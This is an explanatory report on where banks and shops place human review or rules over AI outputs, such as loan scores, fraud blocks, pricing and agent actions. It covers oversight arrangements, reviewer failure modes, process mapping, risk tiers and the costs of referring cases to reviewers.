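# Decision checkpoints for AI in retail banking, private banking and shops

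## What a decision checkpoint is

A decision checkpoint is a point in a firm's work where the output of an AI system must meet a stated rule, or pass a person's review, before it takes effect. Banks need checkpoints when software scores a loan application or stops a payment, and shops need them when software proposes a price or a stock order. At each checkpoint, the firm must settle whether the system or a person decides, and which can overrule the other.

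### One loan application

A customer applies on her phone for a €15,000 car loan. The example is hypothetical, but its steps are ordinary.

She uploads a payslip, and software reads her income from it and fills in the form. The bank can accept that figure or ask her for more documents. A second system compares her device, address and account with known frauds and returns a fraud score. The bank sends files that score above its threshold to an investigator, but hers scores below it and moves on. A credit model then estimates her chance of default at 6%. This bank approves everyone under 4%, declines everyone over 10% and sends the cases in between to a loan officer, so her application joins the loan officer's queue.

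*CredWise* (2026), a proposed design for credit assessment, shows the reviewer four separate things: the default probability with the factors that raised or lowered it, the relevant passages of lending policy, figures from a database, and a written summary. In this bank, the officer's screen also shows a recommendation to decline. The officer notices that the applicant changed jobs two months ago, which explains a gap in her income. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) includes a recent job change among the circumstances a loan officer is expected to weigh. He approves the loan. A language model drafts the letter, and he reads it and sends it. After she signs, an AI agent checks the contract and releases the money.

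AI outputs entered this process at six places, and a person looked at three of them. "Was there a human involved?" is therefore a poor question to ask about a loan, because the answer is yes even though no one looked at the AI output from the payslip.

Each of these places is a decision point, a step in a business process where the firm takes one of several possible courses with a customer, a product or a payment. A decision point is a checkpoint only if a rule or a reviewer comes between the AI output and its effect. The fraud threshold is therefore a checkpoint, although no person reviews the output there. The payslip step is a decision point without a checkpoint if the income figure goes into the form unchecked. If the software misread that figure, the credit model would compute a default probability from the wrong income, and even a careful officer would be weighing a wrong probability.

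The outputs in the example also differ in form. A score is a number that leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold for it. A recommendation proposes a course of action, such as "decline". A draft is a text or plan that a person can edit before using it. An action is something the system carries out itself, such as releasing the money. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, because authority to do one does not include authority to do the next. The form of the output matters more than the sophistication of the model. The OCC, a US bank supervisor, tells its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

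### Who decides

Firms can divide the work between system and person in four ways.

The system may decide alone. The 13 supervised banks in the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) said that AI models support human decisions on credit, but that banks sometimes automate small loans to ordinary customers. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) add that the banks aim for more human validation where the risk is higher, and they warn against generalising from so small a sample.

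The system can also decide within limits and refer the rest, as the bank did with its 4% and 10% lines. Referring a case means sending it to a person because the rules or the score do not settle it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), lists as a flawed assumption the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases by themselves. A customer who is unusual in a way the model cannot detect gets an ordinary score, so no person sees her file. The firm therefore has to set the limits itself and base them on more than the score. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator (IMDA), suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as payments, and for behaviour far from the norm.

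In the third arrangement, the system recommends and a person decides. People usually picture a loan officer working this way. In the lending scenario in *AI and Human Oversight*, the officer can also pause the system if there are signs of systematic bias.

The fourth reverses the order, so that a person decides first and the system checks the decision, as when an adviser puts together a portfolio and software flags a holding that breaks the client's limits. The person forms a view before the system's output can influence it. This saves the firm little labour, which is presumably why it attracts less enthusiasm.

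In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, reported by The Stack, 2% of AI use cases involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey also found that 55% involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. The successor survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. It found that 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps themselves, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two surveys cannot show a trend because the first survey's figures are shares of AI uses, while the second's are shares of firms. About 100 firms completed the second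 survey, and their answers were self-reported.

### In the loop and on the loop

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's account of the US examiner guidance, gives useful definitions of two kinds of human oversight. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's word for AI.) A human in the loop reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop monitors a running system and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in.

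A loan officer who opens every referred file and signs off each answer is in the loop. His manager, who watches approval rates by the hour and can halt the system if they jump, may be on the loop for the small loans that the system grants alone. A bank that lets the system decide within limits and refers the rest to staff therefore has a human in the loop for some customers and, at best, on the loop for the others.

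A fraud team has less time. An investigator who must release or refuse each suspicious transfer before it leaves is in the loop, and the customer has to wait. An analyst is on the loop if the system blocks transfers in real time while the analyst watches the volume of blocks and the complaints, and loosens a rule that is catching innocent people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes this kind of work as monitoring and intervening, which can mean overriding a decision, changing an input or passing the problem to someone else. An analyst who can see a dashboard but cannot intervene is only monitoring.

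Banks use the phrases more loosely. Some banks at the ECB's workshops said they had a human in the loop if an employee could explain a credit decision to a customer who asked. All the participating banks kept some human involvement in fraud detection, but for some this meant reviewing a case after a client complained. Neither practice meets the definition above, because the output has already taken effect by then.

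### Three settings

Retail banking, which is banking for the general public, combines large volumes with serious consequences for individuals. In *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues highlight customer chatbots, fraud and money-laundering detection, and credit and insurance underwriting as uses of AI. The typical decision points are whether to lend and at what price, whether to block a payment, whether to investigate a money-laundering alert, and, in collections, whom to chase for a late instalment and whom to offer a payment plan. A card payment allows about a second for a decision, while a collections team can usually take a day, so the two need different kinds of review.

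Private banking serves wealthy clients with banking and investment services. It involves far fewer decisions than retail banking, and much larger sums. The bank decides whether to accept a client, which depends on where the client's money came from. It decides which portfolio to propose, subject to a suitability check that the recommendation fits the client's knowledge, finances, aims and tolerance for loss. It also decides what to write to the client, increasingly starting from a machine's draft. A person can realistically read all of these outputs. The banker also has soft information, which is knowledge gained from talking to or knowing a customer that is not in the model's data, such as a pending divorce or a son who will soon take over the business. Soft information lets the reviewer add to what the model provides, but it also gives the reviewer an excuse to ignore a sound warning about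 a long-standing client.

Shops, meaning firms that sell goods to consumers, make the most decisions of the three, most of them small. Software proposes prices, orders stock, approves refunds and raises theft alerts. Nobody can approve ten thousand price changes one at a time, so a shop normally sets limits and reviews the exceptions, such as an order twice the usual size. A wrong price costs little if somebody corrects it by noon, but forty crates of surplus strawberries cost more because they rot. It is a mistake to treat theft alerts as low-stakes routine too, because the person stopped at the door may be innocent, and an apology does not undo a search in front of the neighbours.

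### When a review changes nothing

A person at a checkpoint can trust the system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the output even when it is the better guide. Much of the research measuring automation bias comes from medicine. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee-ligament tears from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure does not show how often the clinicians erred, and it may not apply to lending.

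Apart from bias, a review can fail because of how the firm designed it, even when the officer is alert and sceptical. The 2025 EDPS paper takes four conditions from the research literature: the reviewer needs a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the job. The paper treats time separately, as something the employer has to provide, but in practice it is often the first requirement. An officer with 120 referred files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has under four minutes for each, including the ones that need a phone call.

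More information does not always improve decisions. The same paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. They chose worse when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a limited, easily understood explanation. If a system wrongly recommends declining a loan, a short, clear list of reasons could plausibly lead a loan officer to a worse decision too.

A reviewer can have the formal authority to change an AI decision but be unable to use it freely in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups. Advisers had the formal right to override the result, which means making a decision that departs from the AI output. The EDPS paper reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Overriding the algorithm in those offices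 put an adviser's standing at risk. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), calls for a reviewer with the authority and the competence to change the decision.

A reviewer also needs a reason to disagree. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, had the power to stop a bad notice, but their targets rewarded the number of notices, so they processed them. Both cases come from public agencies, but the same pressure can arise wherever managers set quotas, as they do in banks. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points to a less obvious pressure. If disagreeing with the system takes a written justification and agreeing takes a click, a busy reviewer will learn to agree. Adding reviews can make this worse, since *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes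 that reviewers do poorer work when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

A firm can look for signs of rubber-stamping in its override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the person departs from the AI output. The IMDA framework treats a low rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. DLA Piper is more careful, noting that almost no overrides may mean either excessive reliance or an excellent system. I would put little weight on the rate alone, and a small calculation shows why.

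The override rate alone deserves little weight. Suppose the system errs in 20 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer overrides exactly those 20, an override rate of 2%. A reviewer who overrides 20 cases at random has the same rate, but on average catches only 0.4 of the errors and reverses more than 19 correct decisions.

A check against the right answer separates the two. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes several such checks: planting false outputs among the real ones and recording who catches them, auditing a fixed sample of the logs (10%, for instance), and periodically having reviewers decide without the system. It also proposes a maximum workload per shift and a job description that states the right to override. The supervisor wrote the list as a self-assessment for EU institutions. It describes features that oversight could have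 but doesn't measure how much each one helps.

### What kinds of evidence can settle

Whether a given checkpoint works is a question of fact, and different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of it.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Design methods | Where in a process are the decision points, and which of them need a checkpoint? |
| Theory | Under stated assumptions, when does a referral repay its cost? |
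| Legal and supervisory texts | What must the firm do, and who answers for the result? |
| Experiments | Does showing people an AI output change what they decide, and for better or worse? |
| Operating records | How often do staff override the system, and how did those cases turn out? |
| Surveys | How widespread do firms report an arrangement to be? |
| Case reports | In what ways can a checkpoint fail? |

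## How firms find the decision points in a process

Before a bank or a shop can decide who should check an AI output, it needs a list of the places where AI outputs affect a choice. Firms get that list by mapping the process, in roughly this order:

1. Draw the process as staff really carry it out.
2. Mark every place where a case can go more than one way.
3. For each choice, record the inputs, the rule, who acts on the result and what follows.
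4. Mark where an AI output enters, or soon will.
5. Rank the decision points by risk.
6. Divide the work at each point between system and person.
7. Write down the owner, the reviewer, the override rule and the record to keep.

A team that begins with the AI will find the choices that the software vendor told it about and few others.

### Drawing what staff really do

The procedures manual is a poor source for the first drawing of a process. It may require a clerk to check every payslip, when in practice she checks the ones that look odd and accepts those from the local hospital without checking, because they are always right. If the mapper doesn't record her habit as a decision rule, the bank will replace her with software that treats all payslips alike, without knowing that it has dropped the rule.

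The mapper therefore watches staff handle real files and asks at each step what else could have happened. The mapper also uses the event log, the time-stamped record that workflow software keeps of each case. *Extracting Process-Aware Decision Models from Object-Centric Process Data* (2024) describes decision point analysis, which searches such logs for places where a case's route depends on a decision. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) describes a way to do this while the process is running. The method also tracks how accurate the known rules still are, which data fields occur, and how often cases take each branch. If the share of applications reaching loan officers falls from 30% to 12% in a month when nobody changed the lending policy, either the applicants have changed or the bank has a rule it doesn't know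 about. Logs can't replace watching staff, because they omit checks that nobody records, such as a clerk's glance at a signature.

Listing the inputs to each decision can show that some of them come from an earlier decision. The credit model in *CredWise* uses 18 inputs, including the loan's interest rate and sub-grade. The data come from the US lender Lending Club, which set both when it priced the loan. The model's default probability therefore partly reflects the lender's earlier judgement, and a reviewer who treats it as an independent opinion counts that judgement twice.

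It also pays to measure how long each step takes before adding AI anywhere. Jalali (2026), in *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management*, had 25 groups of students redesign customer onboarding at a fictitious bank. Most groups expected large time savings from AI, and several thought that an agent reading incoming emails would halve the time per case. Their simulations then showed that cases were waiting for two fraud investigators who were already close to full capacity. Faster intake would only have lengthened the investigators' queue, so these groups moved the email agent down their priority lists. (Jalali's "checkpoints" are moments in a redesign project when the team decides whether to use AI at all, so the word has a different meaning there.)

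### Two standard notations

Most firms that draw processes formally use Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN). The Object Management Group, an industry consortium for software standards, publishes the specification as *Business Process Model and Notation* (2014). In a BPMN diagram, a rounded box is a task, a circle is an event such as the arrival of an application, and a diamond is a gateway where the path splits. Lanes show who does each task. The decision point is usually the task just before a diamond, because the choice happens there and the diamond only sends the case down the path that matches the result.

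OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (DMN, 2021) describes how a choice is made. It defines a decision as determining an output from inputs by some logic. In its worked example, a lender first decides whether to decline an application at once, buy data from a credit bureau, or continue without it. The lender then accepts the application, declines it or refers it to a credit officer, who decides the referred cases. The process diagram shows three decision points, and the DMN model behind them contains eleven decisions, including a risk score, two affordability tests and the choice of how much bureau data to buy.

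The automated decisions need logic that gives a result for every possible combination of inputs. The credit officer's decision needs no written logic, but the diagram still shows what information the officer considers.

A common way to write the logic is a decision table. For the bank in the car-loan example, with its lines at 4% and 10%, the table might look like this, with one new column for income:

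| Rule (U) | Default probability | Income figure confirmed? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 4% | yes | approve |
| 2 | under 4% | no | refer |
| 3 | 4% to 10% | - | refer |
| 4 | over 10% | - | decline |

Silver explains in *DMN* that each row is a rule, and that a hyphen means the input is irrelevant to that rule. The U is the table's hit policy, which determines what happens when a case matches several rows. It stands for "unique", meaning that no case may match more than one row. Under a "priority" policy, several rows may match and the table returns the output with the highest priority, so a firm could rank a referral above an approval.

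Whoever writes this table has to decide what happens to a good score that rests on an unconfirmed income.

### Ranking the points

A large bank will find hundreds of decision points and can't watch them all equally closely. Six factors help to rank them.

One obvious factor is the harm a wrong output would cause. Most outputs can be wrong in two ways, so the team has to consider the harm from each. A fraud screen can miss a thief, which costs the bank money, or stop an honest customer, which may leave her unable to pay her rent.

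Reversibility is how easily a firm can undo an error after someone discovers it. A bank can unblock a card in one phone call, but money sent to a fraudster may leave the country within the hour.

The number of cases matters because a faulty rule makes the same error every time, whereas different clerks make different errors. A €3 overcharge on 40,000 accounts comes to €120,000. The ranking should therefore use the harm from one error multiplied by the number of cases that will pass before anybody checks.

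Autonomy is the extent to which the AI's output determines the decision. *AI and Human Oversight* calls this "model influence", the weight the output carries relative to other evidence. A score has high influence if it triggers automatic approval of an application, and less if it is one of five items on an officer's screen.

If nobody can explain an individual result, the customer cannot see what to contest, and the reviewer cannot see what to check. The reviewer can compare a reason such as "income too low for the instalments" with the payslip, but can do little with a result of 11% and no explanation.

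The last factor, which teams easily overlook, is whether anyone would notice an error. A wrong approval shows up as missed payments, but a wrong decline usually goes unnoticed because the applicant borrows elsewhere or not at all, and the bank doesn't learn whether she would have repaid. A bank that watches only its default rate will believe its model is doing well even if the model is turning away thousands of good customers.

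#### From factors to tiers

*AI and Human Oversight* combines model influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. Consequence covers the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of detecting the error in time, although the framework has no formula for weighing the three. The result is a grid with five risk levels:

| Risk level | Ratings for influence and consequence |
|---|---|
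| High | both high |
| Medium-high | one high, the other medium |
| Medium | both medium, or one high and the other low |
| Low-medium | one medium, the other low |
| Low | both low |

At the highest risk level, a person keeps authority over the decision and the system only advises, which the paper calls human-in-command. Medium and medium-high risks call for a human in the loop, and lower risks for a human on the loop. The paper rates automated loan approval as high risk because its influence and consequence are both high. It rates scheduling hospital appointments as low to medium.

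The grid is easy to use but has two weaknesses. First, the paper treats credit inconsistently. It calls for human-in-command in the loan scenario, but an earlier passage gives credit approval as a typical case for a human in the loop.

The more serious weakness is that the grid is circular. If the bank follows it and hands loan decisions to an officer, the model's influence drops to medium and the risk drops to medium-high. The grid's recommendation for that risk level is the lighter oversight that the bank has just ruled out. The bank can avoid this by ranking each decision point as if the system acted alone, before counting any safeguards.

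A firm can do that with three tiers:

- **High:** a person decides each case before anything happens. This tier is for serious harm that is hard to undo.
- **Medium:** the system decides within written limits and refers the rest. This is for serious harm that the firm can undo, or lesser harm that it can't.
- **Low:** the system decides, and staff monitor it and check samples. This is for lesser harm that is easy to undo.

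A decision point moves up one tier if an error would probably stay hidden or if nobody could explain an individual result. The size of the harm already includes the number of cases. Autonomy does not affect the ranking, because every point is ranked as if the system acted alone.

A firm should never move a decision point to a lower tier because of high volume. If it has more high-tier cases than its reviewers can handle, it may hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases, but relabelling the cases "medium" does not change the risk to customers. The law also requires some checkpoints regardless of tier.

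### A loan process, mapped

The following invented map extends the car-loan example from the identity check to what the bank does if the borrower falls behind. A real map would name a person in the last column, because a post such as head of fraud may be vacant.

| Decision point | AI output | Tier | Who decides | Override rule | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Score for match between face and ID | Medium | System for clear matches, clerk for the rest | Clerk may accept a poor match after seeing a second document | Head of onboarding |
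| Income reading | Income figure from payslip | Medium | System if the figure matches salary payments, otherwise clerk | Clerk may correct the figure and keeps the payslip image | Head of loan operations |
| Fraud screen | Fraud score | Medium | System below the threshold, investigator above it | Only an investigator may clear a file, with a written reason | Head of fraud |
| Approval, up to 10% default probability | Default probability | Medium | System under 4%, loan officer from 4% | Officer may approve or decline and writes one line either way | Head of consumer credit |
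| Decline, over 10% | Recommendation to decline | High | Loan officer | Officer may approve or decline and writes one line either way | Head of consumer credit |
| Approval letter | Draft | Low | System sends, staff read 50 a week | Any employee may stop a letter | Head of loan operations |
| Payout | Payment prepared by an agent | High | Payments clerk | Clerk may hold a payment without giving a reason | Head of payments |
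| Arrears action | Suggestion: payment plan or debt collectors | High | Collections officer | Officer may choose a plan alone, but needs a second signature to choose collectors against the suggestion | Head of collections |

For each case, the bank also keeps the AI output, the model version, what the reviewer saw, the decision and the time. The bank needs the record of what the reviewer saw to tell later whether an officer was careless or misinformed.

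The ranking changes how this bank handles applicants over 10%, whom it has until now declined automatically. A decline does serious harm, but the bank can reverse it if the applicant complains, so it starts in the medium tier. It moves to high because wrong declines stay hidden. Rule 4 in the decision table should therefore end in "refer". This gives the officers more files, and whether a referral is worth its cost is a separate calculation. Income reading moves from low to medium because its errors also stay hidden, since a misread payslip figure looks like any other number once it is in the form.

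The override rules for loans require officers to write one line whether or not they agree with the system. This removes the incentive DLA Piper described for officers to agree with it.

Payout is in the high tier because the bank may not get the money back. Changing the process is often better than adding a reviewer, because a clerk who releases 60 payments a day will soon stop reading them. The bank could hold each payment for a day and send it only to an account that passed the identity check. It could then reverse most errors, and payout could move to the medium tier.

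### One person answers for each row

A RACI matrix records who does what. R (responsible) marks the person who does the work and A (accountable) the one who answers for the result. C (consulted) marks people whom the firm asks beforehand, and I (informed) those whom it tells afterwards. For the decline row, the matrix might read:

| Activity | Loan officer | Head of consumer credit | Fraud investigator | Model team | Applicant |
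|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a loan application | R | A | C | I | I |

Suppose the bank also gives the head of data science an A, because the default probability comes from her team's model. In March, declines among self-employed applicants double. The head of consumer credit assumes the model is faulty and waits for a repair. The head of data science sees that the model performs as it did in testing and assumes the credit department has tightened its policy. Each considers the other accountable, so the declines continue. The bank can avoid this by giving her a separate row, "approve a new version of the model", where hers is the only A.

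Deloitte's *AI Operating Models in Banking* gives another hypothetical example of similar confusion. An automated workflow covers credit, fraud and customer messages. A complaint reveals that its decisions conflict, and each senior manager believes someone else is accountable.

Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025), in *HADA*, give a full matrix for a retail bank's loan decisions. HADA is a software design in which each role, from business manager to customer, talks to the credit model through its own AI agent. In the matrix, the business manager is accountable for an individual loan decision, the customer is consulted and the software is responsible. "Responsible" here can only mean that the software carries out the decision, since nobody can discipline it or ask it to do better. The manager answers for thousands of decisions she never sees, which is defensible only because she also approves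 each new version of the model before it goes live.

In the scripted story that accompanies the design, a data scientist adds the applicant's ZIP code to the model because this reduces expected credit losses, and the manager quickly approves the new version. A customer later complains that ZIP codes can reflect income and lead to indirect discrimination, and the ethics manager has the feature removed. Under the matrix, the ethics manager has no part in optimising the model and is only informed (I) when the business manager approves it. Listing her as consulted (C) at approval would have given her a say before the change affected any customer.

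### Choices that nobody marked

The choice to include the ZIP code is an example of a hidden decision point. It affected every applicant, but it happened in a data scientist's notebook and appears on no process diagram. The risk score in OMG's loan example reflects a similar choice, since it adds up points for age, marital status and employment status.

Cut-off scores are the most common case. *CredWise* leaves the final decision to a human reviewer, but classifies an applicant as a predicted default once the calibrated probability reaches 0.23. The label the reviewer sees therefore depends on a cut-off someone else chose. If a bank declined everyone above that cut-off, it would make financial sense only if a default cost about 3.3 times what a repaid loan earns (0.77 divided by 0.23). A bank with different margins should set a different cut-off, and the process map needs to show who sets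 it.

Default settings determine the outcome when nobody acts. For example, a fraud system might hold a suspicious payment for 24 hours and then release it if no investigator has opened the file. Investigators would decide these cases on a quiet day, but the timer would release them after a long weekend. Missing data raise the same problem. In OMG's example, some applications skip the credit bureau, so the routing rules must handle an empty credit score.

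The order of a work queue can also decide what happens to a customer. Suppose a collections team can call 100 late customers a day and receives 120 new names each morning, sorted by the amount owed. The 20 with the smallest debts don't get a call that day. If larger debts keep arriving, those 20 never hear about the payment plan that the team offers by phone, even though nobody decided to withhold it from them.

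A summary can mislead even a conscientious reviewer. A loan officer who reads a one-page summary of a 30-page file makes his own decision, but a language model chose the facts he bases it on. If the summary omits the job change that explains a gap in income, he may wrongly refuse the loan even if he reasons carefully. He can't detect the omission from the summary, so someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the full files.

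The hardest decision points to find are old manual steps where staff caught errors nobody had asked them to catch. For example, the clerk who typed in payslips also noticed when two applicants sent the same one. Deloitte calls such steps "load-bearing friction" and gives the hypothetical example of a manual compliance review that routinely caught bad data from an outside supplier. When the bank automates the process, the review disappears and large amounts of bad data get through. Deloitte sells advice on this subject, but its suggestion to list which controls the firm has kept, rebuilt and retired is sensible. The mapper can also ask everyone whose step is about to be removed what they stopped or corrected last month.

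### When an agent chooses its own steps

A process map assumes that the steps come in a known order, but AI agents weaken that assumption. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) defines such systems partly as ones whose designers do not fully fix the flow of work in advance. BPMN was not built for this. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), a proposal for software development teams, notes that the notation has no native way to represent autonomous agents or disagreement between them.

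Several proposals try to fix the notation. *BPMN4CAI* (2026), written for conversational AI, adds a gateway with its own decision logic, threshold and criteria, and an event that hands the case to a person. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) keeps the ordinary BPMN diagram as the model of the work and lets agents act within that structure. The manifesto *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) uses the term "framed autonomy" for the general idea that agents act freely within explicit limits.

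An agent may not follow a fixed sequence of steps, so a firm has to attach approval to types of action instead of numbered steps. An arrears agent, for example, might be allowed to read accounts and draft messages freely, send only messages that follow an approved template, and agree payment plans of up to three months. It would always need a collections officer's approval before reporting a default to a credit bureau or passing a debt to collectors, whatever steps it had taken before.

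The rules need to cover totals and sequences of actions as well as single actions. An agent allowed to grant a three-month plan can grant a full year by renewing it three times. Changing a customer's account number and releasing a payment are each routine, but releasing a payment right after changing the account number is a classic fraud. Deloitte adds that the firm should decide before launch what triggers escalation, who receives the case, and which outcome stops the workflow immediately.

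### How much testing stands behind these methods

There is very little evidence, at least in firms, that these methods improve decisions. *AI and Human Oversight* illustrates its grid with three scenarios but doesn't test whether firms that use it make fewer bad decisions, and the failures Deloitte describes are hypothetical.

HADA went a little further, in that Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta checked their list of roles in three workshops with specialists in credit risk, compliance and data science. The credit model, which the abstract calls a production model, was trained on a public set of 614 loan applications, to which the researchers added ZIP codes. They tested the system in a sandbox with scripted scenarios and 36 simulated dialogues. These tests show that the software can pass a complaint to the right role, but not that a busy ethics manager would act on it.

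In Jalali's trial, human participants made real revisions. Several groups added a human approval step to their fraud screening after finding that their language model's structured output was unreliable. But the participants were students, the trial had no comparison group, and the method's designer assessed their work.

The wider literature has the same weakness. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations turn principles for responsible AI into working controls. Many propose architectures or prototypes, but fewer evaluate them in realistic production settings. BPMN's wide use shows that firms can draw process maps, but it is weak evidence that the maps contain the decision points that matter.

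A firm can cheaply estimate how many decision points it has missed by having two teams map the same process separately. Suppose one team finds 20 decision points, the other finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If its 18 are also 60% of all the decision points, the total is 30. Together the teams have listed 26, so about four are still missing. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If both rely on the procedures manual, they will agree closely and miss the same points, so the estimate will be too low.

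## When sending a case to a person is worth the cost

A review takes paid time, and the reviewer will sometimes be wrong. A firm should therefore refer a case only when the expected cost of the best automatic choice is higher than the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors. The expected cost of an error is its cost multiplied by its probability. A doubtful score alone does not justify a referral, because the reviewer may be no better than the system at that kind of case.

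### A fraud example

Take a bank that screens payments, with invented costs. Passing a fraudulent payment costs €400, blocking a genuine one costs €20, and a review costs €4. The analyst is right 90% of the time, on fraudulent and genuine payments alike. If p is the probability of fraud, the three choices have these expected costs:

- pass: 400p
- block: 20(1 − p)
- review: 4 + 0.1 × [400p + 20(1 − p)] = 6 + 38p

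Without an analyst, the bank would pass payments with p below 20/420, or about 4.8%, where 400p = 20(1 − p), and block the rest. With an analyst, review is cheaper than passing if 6 + 38p < 400p, which means p is above 6/362, or about 1.7%. Review is cheaper than blocking if 6 + 38p < 20 − 20p, which means p is below 14/58, or about 24%. The bank should refer payments between these two thresholds to the analyst.

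The same algebra gives a different band for each level of accuracy:

| Analyst is right | Expected cost of review | Review pays for p between |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 1% and 80% |
| 90% | 6 + 38p | 1.7% and 24% |
| 70% | 10 + 114p | 3.5% and 7.5% |
| 60% | 12 + 152p | no value |

In the last row, the analyst is right 60% of the time, which is better than a coin toss, but review is never the cheapest option. It beats passing only if p is above 4.84%, and it beats blocking only if p is below 4.65%. Review can save the most when p is 4.8%, where passing and blocking each cost about €19. Even there, the analyst has to be right more than 60.5% of the time to earn back the €4 cost of review, so the bank should leave the decision to the software.

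### From the reject option to learning to defer

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may "reject" a case instead of guessing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the standard modern version, in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a fixed penalty c, less than 0.5. The system should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − c. If c is 0.1, that probability must be at least 90%.

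Chow's rule sets a flat charge for not answering and doesn't account for a reviewer's mistakes. In the fraud example, this is the same as assuming an analyst who never errs, as in the first row of the table. A bank that applied the rule with a €4 charge would refer payments with a fraud probability of up to 80%. If its analyst is right 90% of the time, the bank would do better to block every payment above 24%.

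In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel replaced the fixed penalty for sending a case to a person with a penalty based on the errors of the particular person who receives it. They called this method learning to defer. Engineers train the system on the final decisions, whether the system or the person made them, so it learns both what to predict and when to pass a case on. They proved that learning to defer reduces to the reject option, which uses the fixed penalty, when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

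Their example is a system that detects skin cancer but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the system should answer despite its uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to bias. If loan officers treat one group of applicants more harshly than the model does, the bank should refer fewer of that group's files to them.

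A firm can also buy information instead of an analyst's time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a bank that can pay for an account's recent transactions or for a report on the customer's device before one of two models assesses a payment. For a given model, the extra data are worth buying only if the gain in accuracy covers the fee. A lookup that costs a few cents could make a €4 review unnecessary for many payments.

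### When there are too few reviewers

The simple rule treats each case separately, as if an analyst were always free. In practice analysts' time is limited, so the bank should prioritize the cases where review saves the most money. In the example, reviewing a payment with a fraud score of 20% saves €2.40 compared with blocking it, while reviewing one at 5% saves €11.10, yet a queue sorted by fraud score would put the 20% payment first.

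An equivalent method is to raise the notional price of a review until the team can handle the referrals. At €10 instead of €4, the band for the 90% analyst narrows to 3.3–13.8%.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, present a deferral system that limits each analyst's workload. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about a given alert. A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts to minimize the expected cost of errors while giving each analyst a set number.

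Researchers tested a system that assigns fraud alerts to analysts or a classifier, using a public set of a million synthetic bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, and nine simulated analysts. On average, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. In one of the two settings with the researchers' main cost ratio, errors cost 3.4 per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1, compared with 4.0 when alerts were assigned at random and 4.6 when the classifier decided them all. The system did no better than random assignment in one of the six settings, where it could not predict which analysts would be right. The researchers fixed everyone's share of the alerts in advance, so the test is evidence about who should get which alert, but offers little evidence about how many alerts should go to a person.

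How long analysts have to review a payment can matter as much as how many analysts there are. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. Pix payments settle within seconds and the sender's bank can't reverse them. In 2025 the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in the claims it accepted. A bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation the payment goes through if no analyst has decided by then.

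In a simulation with six analysts spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired under a fixed rule. Scheduling the same working hours to match the daily pattern of payments cut this to 2%. When the researchers halved the team, 77% of alerts expired under the fixed rule, compared with 12% under a rule that raised the alert threshold as the queue grew.

With six analysts, victims lost 12% of their money under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-aware rule. The fixed rule did better because it also blocked the highest-scoring payments outright, without using analyst time. With three analysts, victims lost a little under a third under either rule. A threshold that suits a full team can lose its advantage when half the team is away, so whoever sets it needs to know how many analysts will be working. The size of the effect in a real bank is uncertain, because the researchers had to assume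 how long a review takes and how often analysts are right.

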